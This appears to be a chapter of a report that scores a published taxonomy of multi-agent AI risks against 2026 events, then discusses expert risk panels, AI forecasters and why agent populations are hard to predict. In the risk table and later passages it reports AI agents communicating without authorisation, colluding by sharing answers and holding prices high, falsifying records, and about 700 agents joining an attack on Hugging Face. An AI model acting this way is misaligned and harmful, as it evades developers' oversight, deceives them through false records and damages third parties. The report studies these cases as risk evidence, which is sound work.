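Wu and Xiao chose what to predict and then built the populations, which is easier than foreseeing what will happen in populations that nobody designed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists what could go wrong when AI agents interact, under ten headings with 33 more specific entries. It was published in February 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It gives no dates or probabilities, so most of it can be scored only on whether it predicted the right kinds of problem. The table compares the headings with OpenAI's two unplanned agent populations of 2026 and the experiments on pricing agents.

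| Risk | Evidence by late 2026 | Had it appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together | One agent's mailbox went unused, and another agent allowed only 40 seconds for a veto | Yes |
| Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Investigators noticed no free-riding in July | Not in these cases |
| Collusion: agents cooperate when they should not | Agents shared answers on DseWiki, and pricing agents kept prices high in experiments | Yes |
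| Information asymmetries: some agents know what others do not | Agents could not see how the scorer worked, and some falsified records | Partly |
| Network effects: errors spread, or similar agents fail together | Hundreds of agents shared a false belief about the scorer | Yes |
| Selection pressures: training rewards bad behaviour | OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded unauthorised messages | Yes |
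| Destabilising dynamics: agents' reactions feed on one another | The flash crash had come much earlier and involved simpler programs | Not in these cases |
| Commitment and trust: agents cannot rely on one another | One agent accidentally impersonated another, and some began signing messages | Partly |
| Emergent agency: a group has abilities or goals that its members lack | The group probably reached some goals that no single agent could have | Partly |
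| Multi-agent security: groups create new kinds of attack | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | Yes |

Five of the ten risks had clearly appeared and three had partly appeared. This is a good result, but less impressive than it looks, because the headings are broad, most of the evidence comes from one company's agents, and Hammond and colleagues based their list on events that had already happened, including the flash crash and the rise in German petrol prices.

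Experiments have also found miscoordination and conflict between AI agents. In a test of miscoordination, researchers trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, which differ on which way to pull over for an ambulance. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. In a benchmark used to study conflict, language models shared resources such as a lake full of fish. Even the best models avoided using up the resource in only 54% of runs.

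Hammond and colleagues also expected miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems improved, while conflict and collusion could get worse. OpenAI's report that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose during one training run fits this forecast. A proper test would require giving the same tasks to several generations of models.

The most surprising development in 2026 was that agents found one another when their developer meant to keep them apart, and none of the 33 entries describes this. Hammond and colleagues expected agents to meet because companies were deploying more of them, but the July population formed inside a test. The list also has no entry for agents that give up their own chance of success to help the group. Its closest match is a general warning that developers were testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact.

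A later list, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), includes risks that Hammond and colleagues had not considered, such as "agent exit". It uses imagined scenarios of how agents might behave in an electricity grid and in social welfare. A longer list will miss fewer surprises, but fewer outcomes would count against it. Researchers could make such lists easier to test by stating which risks they expect first and which they think unlikely.

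### Expert panels and AI forecasters

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to put probabilities on 24 AI risks over the next five years. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Assuming companies and governments took no further precautions, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical precautions, no risk fell below 5%.

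It is hard to work out what these figures imply together. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 89%.

But the risks overlap, since an AI-designed weapon could count under several of them. If they overlapped completely, the chance would be only 21.5%. A $100 billion loss is also a far less extreme threshold than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not measured frequencies. Nobody can score them fully until 2030.

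Questions that can be settled within a few months give a much faster test, and AI systems now do well on them. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Metaculus also compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

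These results are about short-range questions. Xu and colleagues explain that small errors grow with time in some complex systems, so a forecaster who is accurate about next week can be useless about next year. The AI forecasters' record is therefore little evidence of whether they could predict what agent populations will be like in 2030. They might be more useful for predicting the results of the next experiment. For example, before a developer enlarges a population from 100 agents to 1,000, AI and human forecasters could each estimate how many agents will break a rule.

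### What makes agents easier or harder to predict than people

Researchers can copy a population of agents and run it again, which is the main advantage of studying them. Music Lab needed more than 14,000 people to create its parallel worlds, and researchers could not rerun the childhoods in the Fragile Families study. A developer can start the same group of agents 1,000 times. If none of the runs goes badly wrong, the true rate of such failures under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. Reruns can show how much the outcome varies, though not exactly what will happen in real use. They are less informative for agents that deal with the public, because the developer cannot copy the customers.

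One disadvantage is that developers replace models every few months, and Wu and Xiao's baseline shifted within days. A forecaster can reduce this problem by repeating a few simple measurements whenever a model changes, as long as the company announces the change.

Copies of one model also fail together. If 1,000 people each have an independent 10% chance of misreading a notice, the number who misread it will almost always be between 80 and 120. If 1,000 copies of a model have the same 10% chance but either all misread it or all read it correctly, the average is still 100, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. Large human groups are often easier to predict than individuals because their separate mistakes partly cancel out, but a large group of identical agents may be no easier to predict than one agent.

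Tests can also differ from real use. When Wu and Xiao had language models play complete games instead of making single decisions, the models nearly always gave until the final round. They did so under all twelve versions of the instructions, even when the cost and return of giving changed. The wording of the game may have prompted the models to be generous, but a forecaster who relied on these games would conclude that the agents don't respond to incentives.

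Even a realistic test can leave out a pathway. OpenAI did not intend its agents in the July test to communicate, so a forecaster working from the intended design would have set their exposure to one another's messages at zero. The forecast would then have failed even if every later step of the calculation had been correct.
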